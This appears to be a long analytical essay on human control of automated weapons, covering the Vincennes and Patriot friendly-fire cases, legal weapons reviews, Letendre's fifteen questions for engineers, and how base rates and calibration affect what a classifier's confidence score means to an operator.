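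Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the threat had been real, a crew that waited might have lost the radar and perhaps their lives. It would have helped the crew to see on the screen how many seconds they could wait and still defend themselves. Seeing the reason for the classification and the tracks of aircraft returning to base would also have given them grounds for doubt.

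On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). According to Breaking Defense, the army had by then introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reported that the board found that the systems had too much autonomy, that combat identification had performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The last finding is the most relevant to what a crew could see, because if a battery's own radar supplies both the track and the label, the crew have nothing independent to compare them with.

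Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports the panel's finding that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and, apparently, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of its eleven targets were mistakes. In another incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The panel still called Patriot a substantial success. That may have been true against ballistic missiles, but an operator can learn little from a success rate against missiles about how far to trust the system when an aircraft is coming in to land. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel's remark that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise", and its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it.

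### Why the crews believed it

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information Aegis generated, he might not have fired. The Patriot crew did rely on their system, and it misled them. Telling operators to trust the system more would have helped on the Vincennes but not with the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less might have done the reverse. Both crews needed a quick way to check a claim against another source.

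Stress is the best-known explanation for the Vincennes shootdown. Because the tapes and the testimony differed, Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded from their advice that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He called the coordinator's reports "scenario fulfillment", meaning he had unconsciously made the evidence fit what he already expected. This would explain why someone reported a descent while his console showed a climb, but so would swapping two similar numbers, and the tapes cannot show which happened. A 1992 thesis in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* offers organisational and contextual factors as an alternative to stress.

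Expectation of attack clearly mattered, since the air-warfare adviser admitted that the holiday warning and the F-14s at Bandar Abbas had influenced him. Yet some of the crew of the Sides, which was operating in the same tense waters, identified the aircraft correctly. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats and the airliner was not flying straight at it. Expectation was probably necessary for the mistake, but not enough to produce it.

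The inquiry gives good support for improving the displays. Fogarty recommended that the navy consider putting altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted it to look into adding "ascending" or "descending". But the officers might not have read better screens. Rogers was using his own display to follow the gunboats and did not usually read altitudes from his console. His adviser had the altitude directly in front of him and, according to Crist, did not try to check it. Investigators could not recover what either man had selected on his display, so this part of the account depends on testimony.

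Much of the failure also lay in how the crew divided the work. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving a less experienced officer in the post that normally checked such reports. Crist thought this had removed a second check. The tapes suggest that the replacement struggled, repeatedly pressing the wrong button when the system prompted him to select a weapon. Another operator requested a radar assignment more than twenty times. Fogarty nevertheless judged the ship adequately trained and found no negligent or culpable conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the reviewers faulted the adviser for not verifying what he passed on, but the Secretary of Defense ordered the one administrative censure in Crist's review withdrawn.

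For the Tornado, the evidence points more strongly to training and doctrine. The British board said the Patriot crew was fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. John Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, is quoted in Breaking Defense as arguing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The two judgements are compatible, because a crew can follow every procedure and still add nothing to the computer's decision if no one has taught them when the computer goes wrong.

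*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis. It concluded that organisations can use the same technologies differently, and that their choices of doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. This fits the Tornado case well but the Vincennes badly, because the Vincennes crew went wrong by believing one another over the machine. Keeping people in charge, as the navy does, is a sensible defence against a faulty classification by the machine, but it does not protect a captain from a faulty report by his own crew. CSET acknowledges that mishaps can still happen where efforts against automation bias succeed.

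*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation that discusses both systems, argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. That was true of the missing altitude display, at least for the Vincennes crew that day, but less true of Patriot in 2003. Without redesigning the weapon, the army could have loaded the Mode 1 codes, connected the battery to headquarters before giving it authority to fire, and trained crews on false alarms.

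## Lawyers begin to question engineers, 2012 to 2020

The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude, and Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Both faults existed before either crew had to make a decision, and a peacetime examination could have found them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives military lawyers a reason to look for such faults, because it requires every state that has joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. This check is known as a legal review.

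Backstrom and Henderson (2012), in *New capabilities in warfare*, asked what a lawyer conducting such a review needs to know about the engineering. Backstrom managed engineering quality in the car industry, and Henderson was a legal officer in the Royal Australian Air Force. They wrote that a lawyer reviewing a sword needs to know little beyond what anyone can see. A crossbow may shoot crooked because of a bad design or because the maker departed from the design, and with long-range weapons small differences between production batches matter more. If a weapon recognises its own targets, the lawyer also has to find out what it will treat as a target.

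### What a weapon takes for a target

According to research that Backstrom and Henderson cite, a nine-year-old girl who weighs 40 kilograms exerts a force of 167 kilograms on the ground when she runs downhill barefoot, and a running man exerts 213. Either could set off an anti-vehicle mine that fires under a load of 150 kilograms, a threshold that seems high enough to spare people on foot. The mine could pass every test of whether it fires at that load and still kill the girl, because the mistake is in the specification.

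More elaborate mines compare a vehicle's signature with a catalogue to tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones. Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon that also checked for civilians near its target. If a civilian car is driving beside an army lorry, such a mine may identify the lorry correctly and destroy both. A lawyer who asked only how well the mine recognises lorries would miss this risk. Backstrom and Henderson thought the mine could still be lawful, but only if commanders placed it where civilians are unlikely to be or kept a person watching.

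One method of automatic target recognition scans an object with a laser and compares the image with stored three-dimensional patterns. It can use features as small as 15 centimetres from a kilometre away. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by a joint task force of two US government advisory boards, one for defence and one for intelligence. The report found that target recognition had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable on real data. Software had done better when it only had to detect changes at an airfield and alert an analyst, who worked out what had changed.

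Backstrom and Henderson also imagined a system that learns what targets look like from those that people have already approved. In one version the operator sees a simplified picture of likely targets but can still open the original images and recordings. In another, the operator gets only the results, for example a symbol for a vehicle with three figures beside it:

- one rider: 99 per cent
- body matches Colonel John Smith: 75 per cent
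- voice matches Colonel John Smith: 90 per cent

An operator who could play the recording might notice that the voice came from a radio broadcast. The 90 per cent figure could be accurate even if the colonel was somewhere else.

Backstrom and Henderson argued that a person overseeing a weapon is a legal safeguard only if that person carries out a genuine review. An operator who just sees an icon for a hostile target and presses a button adds nothing, unlike one who considers the data independently or looks for civilians in the area. Too much data can prevent such a review, so they suggested that software recommend firing only when the area is clear of non-military objects. Otherwise it could show how to hit the target without recommending an attack. Withholding the recommendation in this way seems useful, but deciding when the area is clear requires software that can detect civilians near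 a target, and they wrote that they knew of no weapon that could do this.

### How often it is wrong

To program a weapon to apply the legal standard of reasonable certainty, someone would have to express the standard as a number. Backstrom and Henderson use 95 per cent as an example and add the sensors' margin of error to it. If the measurements could be out by one percentage point either way, an object has to match by at least 96 per cent. If they could be out by ten, it would have to match by 105 per cent, which is impossible, so the weapon should not fire by itself, though it could still alert a person. Software that is usable on a clear day may therefore be unusable in dust, and an operator needs to know whether it is usable in the current conditions.

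Suppose experience has shown that a 90 per cent match reliably indicates an enemy vehicle, and a new object matches by 81 per cent. Lowering the threshold to accept such objects would catch more real vehicles but also let in more false targets. Backstrom and Henderson thought that more false alarms might be tolerable if a person independently reviews each one. That is true only until there are too many to review.

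They wrote that an armed force may be content with a munition that explodes 95 per cent of the time, but that for a weapon that recognises its own targets, the same figure means firing at an unlawful target one time in twenty. They asked whether anyone would accept that error rate.

Software that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the targets it identifies. Suppose that ten of the thousand vehicles in an area are missile launchers, and that the software classifies 95 per cent of launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles correctly. It will identify nine or ten of the launchers but also mistake about fifty other vehicles for launchers, so roughly five in six of its targets will be wrong. A lawyer who hears "95 per cent" has to ask what it is a percentage of, and how common real targets were in the test.

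Engineers also have to run enough tests. Backstrom and Henderson define reliability as the probability of working correctly for a specified life, at a stated level of confidence. They criticise managers who cut the number of tests to fit the budget and assume that the result will still be informative. A system that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 36 per cent chance of passing twenty independent tests. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in twenty, testers need 59 tests in a row without an error. For one in a hundred, they need 299. Where an armed force can't afford that many, Backstrom and Henderson would restrict how it uses the weapon until experience in the field supplies the missing evidence.

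Even 299 tests without a failure are evidence only about conditions like those tested. Backstrom and Henderson quote a US Air Force study which concluded that highly autonomous systems can receive so many different inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction. They suggest deploying such a system at first with a person giving final approval, then analysing what happened. This would produce realistic data, but mainly about the targets the system proposed rather than those it missed. Unless someone checks afterwards what the approved targets really were, operators' mistaken approvals will count as successes.

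Backstrom and Henderson wanted lawyers involved early, turning their concerns into requirements that engineers can test. For the mine, a lawyer might require that a running person cannot set it off. They admitted that secrecy would make this harder, and that a manufacturer might refuse to explain its software even to the state buying it. Responsibility can also go unassigned when several systems work together. In American experience, no single manager answered for their combined performance, whereas leading car companies assign responsibility for every component and for the whole vehicle.

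Gillespie (2015) was more confident, arguing in *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict* that a properly planned procurement process can produce systems that comply fully with the law. This is plausible for a mine's trigger weight but harder to believe for proportionality, where Backstrom and Henderson likened weighing military advantage against civilian harm to comparing apples and oranges.

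### Keeping induction for people

Steven Harris and Jennifer Narkevicius, specialists in human-system integration (the study of how to fit people and machines together), doubted that engineers could automate target recognition at all. Their article *Appropriate automation* (Control Engineering, 2014) lists it among inherently inductive problems, along with combining data from several sensors, diagnosing any kind of fault or illness, and choosing any action.

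They started from the 1951 view that people are better at induction and machines at deduction, and tried to explain why. Everyone who solves a deductive problem correctly gets the same answer. With an inductive problem, they argued, observers can reach different answers from the same evidence, and no single one is correct. An answer is good if it serves the purpose of whoever needed it. But nobody can observe a purpose, so a machine would have to infer it. That inference is itself induction, so engineers cannot automate induction on its own.

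A blackout at the Superdome stadium in New Orleans in February 2013 shows how equipment can follow its rules and still fail its purpose. According to Harris and Narkevicius, the new electrical equipment did exactly what its documentation specified, and the lights went out. They drew a similar distinction between checking a guess by proving it, as a mathematician can, and checking it by acting on it and finding out whether it helps, as people have to in most other work. They blamed confusion between these two kinds of check for a history of "expert systems" that succeeded in research and failed in use.

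Their rule of thumb was that a person should hold the "induction authority" and a machine should be the "deductive engine". Designers should first identify what they cannot automate, give that work to people, and then build machines to support those people. They thought most designers did the reverse, automating all they could and leaving people to do the rest, as Bainbridge had complained in 1983.

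Deduction can support induction. If the truck by the road is carrying a heavy load of explosives, it should sit lower on its springs than it did on the previous five days. A machine could deduce this, measure the truck in each day's images, and show the soldier the result. The soldier would still have to think of explosives, and of other heavy loads, as possible explanations.

The claim that inductive problems have no correct answer goes too far. The truck either holds explosives or it doesn't, and two soldiers who disagree about it cannot both be right. How much evidence someone needs before acting does depend on their purpose. The argument is therefore a good reason for people to decide what to do with an uncertain conclusion, but a weaker reason to think that a machine could never reach that conclusion.

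Target recognition can be called inductive even though some weapons were already doing it. Software that labels an object "tank" whenever it matches a stored pattern by 90 per cent is applying a rule, which is deduction. The engineers did the inductive part earlier, when they decided that objects matching this well are usually tanks. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell how many tanks and tractors the engineers looked at before they decided.

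In *Assuring Human Control Authority over Autonomous Systems* (2016), Narkevicius and Harris wrote more precisely that a system needs intelligence when its internal model has more parameters than the system can observe. Something has to estimate the missing parameters, because nobody can deduce them from sensor data. For the truck, a camera might supply position, speed and temperature, but not the cargo or the driver's aim. Faster deduction would therefore not help, though something other than a person might be able to make the estimate.

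In 2014 Harris and Narkevicius had already allowed for that. They wrote that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, "may be capable of induction", and they thought such machines might soon force people to revisit the principle. Even then, they would have treated Watson's recommendations as one more source of information for the person in control.

### Letendre's argument

United Nations meetings of experts on autonomous weapons made little or no progress in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In *Lost in Translation*, Canellas and Haga (2016) blamed this on the lack of a shared technical language, which kept participants from understanding one another.

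Letendre, a former law professor who became dean of the faculty at the US Air Force Academy, tried to supply one for the people who design and review weapons. In 2016 Letendre explained the law to engineers in a paper published in the proceedings of a conference on unmanned aircraft, since few engineers read law reviews. The 2020 article explained robotics to lawyers. Both included questions for readers to ask the other profession. Letendre wanted commanders, who remain legally responsible for how their forces use a weapon, to bring lawyers and engineers together when setting its requirements.

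The argument behind the 2020 article can be set out in seven steps:

1. The law of armed conflict requires reasonable judgements about what adversaries intend.
2. Nobody can observe intent, so these judgements are inductive.
3. Machines cannot yet reason inductively.
4. Therefore people must make these judgements.
5. People can make them well only if they have reliable and actionable information.
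6. As machines get faster and people move from approving actions to supervising them, people depend more on what the machine passes on.
7. Therefore lawyers must find out what information the machine shares with its operator.

For the second and third steps, Letendre relies on Harris and Narkevicius, including their remark that intentionality can only be inferred. They were writing about the purpose a control system serves, whereas Letendre applies the remark to the enemy. The remark is true in both cases, but Harris and Narkevicius thought machines could not do induction because a machine cannot observe what its users want. That has little to do with whether a machine could work out what a truck driver is planning, so the citation supports the third step less than it appears to.

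### The engineering behind the questions

Letendre begins with feedback control. A robot receives a command from a person, a plan or another of its components. Its controller compares the command with what the robot is doing and makes a correction. Sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats. A thermostat has one such loop, while a complex robot runs thousands at once. The controller can correct only the errors that its sensors detect, so a robot whose position sensor is off by 300 metres will steer precisely to a point 300 metres from its target.

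A robot's *perceptual space* is the range of data its sensors can gather. For Letendre's robot with a single thermal camera, this is a range of temperatures. Military robots often have a wider perceptual space than people because they can detect infrared or radio signals. The lawyer mainly needs to know what a robot's sensors cannot detect. If a weapon cannot detect a white flag, a person surrendering with one cannot affect its assessment by showing it, however confident that assessment is.

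The *control architecture* is the set of rules by which a robot gets from its model of the world to an action. Letendre describes four kinds:

- A deliberative system senses, plans several possible actions and takes the best. This is slow and needs a lot of memory, so few robots outside surgery work this way.
- A reactive system responds almost by reflex, without a plan.
- A hybrid system combines planning and reflex in layers.
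- A behaviour-based system pursues outward behaviours that its designers have defined, such as following the vehicle in front or not hitting anything.

The architecture limits what a machine can show its operator before it acts. A deliberative system has a plan, which its designers can put on a screen. A purely reactive system has no plan to show, so the operator has to learn in training how it is likely to respond.

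A weapon's programmed behaviours can conflict. In Letendre's example, designers have programmed a weapon not to fire at a child, but to fire at anyone shooting at a friendly soldier. The weapon then encounters a gunman who is holding a child hostage while shooting at a soldier. The designers may have ranked the behaviours, either in a fixed order or in one that changes with the environment. Or they may have given each behaviour a vote and let the weapon act on the combined result. If the rule against firing at a child always ranks first, the weapon holds fire. If the behaviours vote, the outcome depends on their weights, and an operator may have trouble predicting it.

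Letendre writes that a robot learns when it does a task faster or more accurately on later attempts, or uses information it did not have before. To learn, it needs feedback on its performance, a memory, and training that connects the two. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a reward or a punishment. It may fail to credit an action that contributed to a success much later or somewhere else. In supervised learning, an outside teacher, which may itself be an algorithm, marks each decision as good or bad. The teacher can also be wrong, so the system that Backstrom and Henderson imagined, which learns from targets people have approved, would learn from mistaken approvals as well.

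### The fifteen questions

Letendre puts fifteen questions in five groups. In paraphrase, they are as follows.

On autonomy:

1. What range of levels of autonomy does the weapon have?
2. Does its potential autonomy change with the mission or the complexity of the environment, and how?
3. How have scientists tested these levels?
4. How will the level change in typical use, and what is the highest level to expect?

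On the particular system:

5. Is there a list explaining its acronyms?
6. Where can the lawyer read about its capabilities, and how does it compare with a system the lawyer already knows?

On control:

7. What is its perceptual space?
8. What kind of control algorithms does it use, and why?
9. What behaviours is it meant to achieve?
10. How does it resolve conflicts between them?

On learning:

11. What kind of learning did its designers intend?
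12. How does it learn, and how can a person check that it has learned the right lessons?
13. How does it adapt when the battlefield changes? Does it recognise the change itself, or does the operator have to tell it?

On reasoning:

14. What kinds of information and deductive decisions does it share with the operator?
15. For what kinds of inductive decision does it rely on the operator?

The request for a list of acronyms is sensible. Letendre quotes a Marine drone commander whose description of an aircraft and its crew contains about thirty abbreviations, and a lawyer who can't follow it won't get to the other questions.

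The two questions on reasoning concern the operator most directly. The answer to question 14 should list what reaches the operator, including which conclusions the software has already drawn. The answer to question 15 should identify the judgements the designers have left to a person, perhaps without writing them down. If the engineer answers "none", either the machine is judging intent or nobody is. If the engineer names a judgement, the lawyer can check whether the list from question 14 contains what a person would need to make it.

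For Patriot in 2003, an honest answer to question 14 might have been that the crew saw a missile symbol, its course and the result of the electronic query. The answer to question 15 might have been that the crew decided whether the missile was real. A lawyer comparing the two answers could then have asked how the screen would differ if the object were a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and for the Tornado it apparently would have differed very little.

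### Where the argument holds

The third step, that machines cannot yet reason inductively, was explicitly a claim about its time. But the conclusion does not depend on it alone, because Letendre also writes that people, not machines, have to assess and apply the laws of war, and that commanders remain responsible. Those are reasons for a person to decide even if a machine could infer intent. Whatever the reason for having a person decide, that person needs good information. The last three steps are the strongest part of the argument.

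The first step applies to fewer attacks than it seems to. The truck driver's intent matters because it may be the only thing that makes him a lawful target, but an enemy tank or radar is a military objective whatever its crew is thinking. Backstrom and Henderson proposed limiting automatic recognition to a short list of such objects to avoid harder judgements, such as whether an ambulance has lost its protection. A person would still have to consider surrender and nearby civilians, but could do some of that before switching the weapon on.

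This also weakens Letendre's larger conclusion, drawn from the third step, that a fully autonomous weapon "is not technically feasible". A landmine selects its victim and explodes without anyone's approval, and Backstrom and Henderson described sentry guns that may fire or not depending on whether an intruder gives the right password. Engineers could plainly build weapons that attack on their own, but Letendre had reason to doubt that they could build one able to make every judgement the law requires.

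The fourth step also leaves out the possibility that nobody can make the judgement. A person watching a blurred video for eight seconds may be no better than the machine at telling a guard from a shepherd. If so, giving that person the decision does not make it a sound one, and the lawyer might have to advise the force not to use the weapon in that way at all.

Letendre's fifteen questions would start a useful conversation, but an engineer could answer all of them truthfully and leave the lawyer without the facts a review needs. The questions don't list what the operator must receive. If a lawyer had asked question 14 about the Vincennes, an engineer could have correctly replied that Aegis shared every aircraft's altitude with the crew. The lawyer would have had to know to ask where the altitude appeared and whether anyone could see at a glance that it was rising.

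Question 3 asks how scientists tested the levels of autonomy, but none of the fifteen questions asks how often the system is wrong, under what conditions, or after how many trials. Backstrom and Henderson had explained eight years earlier why a review needs those figures. Without them, a lawyer cannot tell whether the information is reliable, and reliability is half of what Letendre says an operator needs.

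The other half is that information must be actionable. None of the questions covers how much time the operator has, even though Letendre warns that as machines speed up, people risk becoming the weakest link and human control risks becoming a "fanciful term". A lawyer could ask how many seconds pass between the alert and the last moment the operator can stop the attack, and how long trained operators took to reach a sound decision in tests. Harris and Narkevicius had recommended simulating and testing such systems with people in the loop, which would produce the second figure. If the second figure is larger than the first, the operator cannot make the judgement in time.

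## When the machine's own output is an inductive guess, 2012 to 2026

The claim that machines cannot reason inductively was already doubtful when Letendre relied on it in 2020. In 2012, a neural network built at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and engineers later applied the same approach to pictures taken from aircraft. Engineers worked out the rules for older target-recognition software themselves, such as how closely an object must match a stored pattern, whereas a neural network's training program works out the rule from examples.

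Suppose engineers want software that distinguishes military trucks from civilian lorries and buses. They collect 20,000 aerial pictures and have people label each one. They then train a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. For each picture, the network produces one score per label. The training program compares these scores with the label a person gave and adjusts the numbers slightly so that this label would score higher. After many rounds, the engineers test the network on pictures they kept out of training.

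A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If the scores are 5 for military truck, 2 for civilian lorry and 0 for bus, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. That gives about 0.95 for the military truck, about 0.05 for the lorry and under 0.01 for the bus.

The operator's screen shows "military truck, 0.95". The arithmetic behind this label is deductive, but the conclusion is inductive, because nothing guarantees that the truck on the road resembles the trucks in the training images. A soldier who expects a truck on the sixth day because one came on each of the previous five makes the same kind of inference. An operator who approves a target because of the label adds a second inductive inference to the software's.

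### How the claim about induction has fared

Harris and Narkevicius wrote in Control Engineering that people could "induce circles around machines". Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) made the more careful claim that computers could beat people at some tasks based on skills and rules, but that people were better at tasks that required judgement and knowledge under significant uncertainty.

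Any classifier that works on new pictures performs induction in the sense of generalising from examples. Forming a hypothesis and finding out whether it holds is harder. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on this in mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and try to settle them. The model looked for counterexamples, tried routes to a proof and recorded the remaining obstacles. A separate copy checked each claimed solution, and the researchers verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean. The model settled nine of the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open.

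Guessing that a conjecture is false, or that a certain method will prove it, goes beyond the evidence just as a guess about a driver does. But Harris and Narkevicius distinguish between proving a guess and acting on it, and by that distinction the experiment shows only that a machine can form hypotheses and test them where a conclusive test exists, while on the road the only such test may be to search the truck.

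*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) argues that command decisions need abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It also argues that machine learning is inductive and that more data or computing power won't make it capable of abduction. This is true of a classifier with three labels, which can't suggest that the driver ran because he saw a snake, but less true of a language model, which can offer ten sensible explanations for his behaviour if asked. Researchers would need to measure how well the model ranks those explanations and how useful it is to a commander.

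Part of the older argument doesn't depend on what machines can do. Someone has to decide what the software is for and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a commander considers attacking a civilian truck 19 times as bad as letting a military one pass, a ratio that no collection of pictures could supply. Leaving the law's other conditions aside, attacking then makes sense only if the truck is more than 95 per cent likely to be military. At exactly 95 per cent, the 5 per cent chance of the worse mistake balances the 95 per cent chance of the lesser one.

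Nor would better software change who answers for a mistake, because the law places its duties on people.

### What a flag is worth

Where real targets are rare, as with the ten missile launchers among a thousand vehicles, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. If 2 per cent of the trucks on a road are military, then out of 10,000 trucks it flags 190 of the 200 military ones and 490 of the 9,800 civilian ones, so about 28 per cent of its flags are right. Out of 10,000 trucks on a road near a base, where 30 per cent are military, the same detector flags 2,850 military trucks and 350 civilian ones, so about 89 per cent of its flags are right. The operator might see the same picture on the screen in both places.

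The general formula, where b is the base rate, s the share of military trucks caught and f the share of civilian trucks wrongly flagged, is:

P(military, given a flag) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to people whom surveillance software flags. An operator who asks for fewer false alarms should also ask how many more military trucks will pass unnoticed.

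*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) proposes giving radar operators the probability that a detection is real, alongside the usual detection and false-alarm rates. In its example, a target is present half the time. If the same were true for the truck detector, its flags would be right 95 per cent of the time, which may be why people easily confuse how often a detector catches its target with how often a flag is right.

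Training can build the same assumption into a network. If half the training pictures showed military trucks, a score of 0.95 may be accurate for that collection but mean only a 28 per cent chance that a truck is military on the road where 2 per cent of trucks are.

More evidence can raise the probability that the flagged truck is military. Suppose a radio receiver picks up a signal from it that military trucks are four times as likely as civilian ones to emit. The signal changes the odds that the truck is military from 190 to 490 to 760 to 490, a probability of about 61 per cent. This calculation works only if the evidence is independent, meaning that whatever fooled the detector about a civilian truck does not also make the radio signal more likely.

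Now suppose the second item is a line in an intelligence summary reporting a military truck on that road, and the analyst wrote it because the detector had raised a flag. The analyst would have written the same line after a wrong flag, so the line is as likely for the 490 civilian trucks as for the 190 military ones, and the probability should stay at 28 per cent. An operator who doesn't know where the line came from might count it as independent evidence and reach 61 per cent. With two such copies, the operator would reach 86 per cent on the basis of one picture.

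Many sources overlap only in part. A second program that analyses the same picture will be misled by some of the same shadows, so the value of its agreement depends on how often it agrees with the first program when the first is wrong. If it agrees with 96 per cent of the correct flags and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, its agreement is only 1.6 times as likely when the flagged vehicle is a military truck as when it is not. That agreement raises the probability of a military truck from 28 per cent to about 38 per cent.

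### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. Of all the labels a well-calibrated system gives with a confidence of 0.8, four in five are correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Engineers sort the system's labels into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more labels:

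ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of labels in band i, N the total number, aᵢ the share that were right and cᵢ the average confidence. With invented figures for 1,000 labels, the calculation looks like this:

| Average confidence | Labels | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
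| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | | | 0.090 |

The labels at 0.95, which an operator is most likely to act on, are overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though an error of 0.09 may sound acceptable.

Good calibration alone doesn't make software useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system can be well calibrated by giving the base rate for every input. On the road where 2 per cent of trucks are military, software that gave every truck a 2 per cent chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell the military trucks from the others. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and stating 50 per cent every time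 gives a score of 0.25.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a right answer. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied software that finds people in infrared pictures taken by drones, where a person covers on average 0.09 per cent of the image. The software draws a box around each person. Under the usual rule, a box is right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. For a person four pixels wide and twelve high, a box that is two pixels too far to one side and one too low shares only 0.30 of that combined area, so it counts as wrong even though it is plainly on the person.

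Among detections that failed this rule and had no other person nearby, 84 per cent passed a measure based on distance. Training the detector to match its confidence to the overlap rule made its calibration worse. In the pictures where people stood out least from the background, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. Neither definition of a correct detection depends on whether the person in the box is a lawful target.

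### What a confidence score misses

A label can be wrong because the sensor data are noisy, the object is unfamiliar, an enemy is deceiving the system or the picture is old. A confidence score usually falls somewhat when the data are noisy, but it often stays high when the object is unfamiliar or an enemy is deceiving the system. It cannot reflect the age of the picture.

Noise includes faults in the sensor and clutter in the scene. In low-resolution infrared images, warm pavement and vehicles can look like pedestrians. Zhang and Su found that their detector's confidence changed when they put the same person against a different background.

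The trouble with unfamiliar objects comes partly from softmax, which only compares the available labels with one another. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give the military truck a confidence of 0.95, and so do scores of −1, −4 and −6. An object that fits every label badly can therefore get the same confidence as one that fits a label well. If the training collection contained no crane lorries, the software must still assign a crane lorry one of the available labels, and "missile launcher" may be the closest.

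*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured this with pictures of birds, some from species the classifier had no label for. The classifier wrongly accepted 16 per cent of the unknown birds as known species, and 44 per cent of the unknown birds that scored 0.9 or more. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, trace such errors to unknown objects that resemble known ones. This is a problem for telling crane lorries from launchers, because the objects most likely to be attacked by mistake are those that look like targets.

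Deception can raise the software's confidence score, because the more a decoy launcher looks like a real one, the higher it scores. Camouflage may prevent detection, in which case there is no score. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises targets in radar images, includes jamming and adversarial perturbations (changes to an input, often small, designed to mislead the software) among the things such software should withstand. An enemy who takes over a video link can also replace the whole picture, and the software may then correctly classify what the false picture shows.

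The age of the picture is a simpler problem. After 20 minutes, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away, while the label on the screen still reads 0.95. A building stays where it is, but its occupants may leave and others may move in. The operator needs the date and time of the picture to judge whether the label may be out of date.

### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

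Lehmann and colleagues tested how well 16 image networks could classify scenes, for example by land cover, in four collections of satellite and aerial images. They added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. The lightest cloud covered about a fifth of the image and the heaviest covered all of it.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
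| Clean images | 84% | about 0.04 on average |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | above 0.2 for 15 of 16 networks |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | between 0.32 and 0.82 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 15% | above 0.6 for 7 of 16 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 66% | below 0.2 for 13 of 16 |

Accuracy unsurprisingly fell when solid cloud hid the scene, but confidence did not fall enough to match, and almost every network became overconfident. The networks' calibration rankings on clean images and under grade 3 cloud were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. An armed force that chose software by its calibration in clear weather would therefore learn almost nothing about how its calibration compared with that of rival software in cloud.

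The common remedies did not solve this. *Temperature scaling* divides all the scores by a constant that engineers choose using clean images. It left the average error of networks trained on satellite and aerial imagery at 0.40 under grade 3 cloud. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the error in severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing warnings on the network's internal activity, which changes when the input does, but whether that would improve calibration is still unknown.

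These corruptions were synthetic and the scenes contained no military targets, so the figures do not apply to a truck detector. The direction of the error is more informative because it was the same for three kinds of corruption with different physical causes. In ordinary image recognition, too, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 per cent for uncorrected networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

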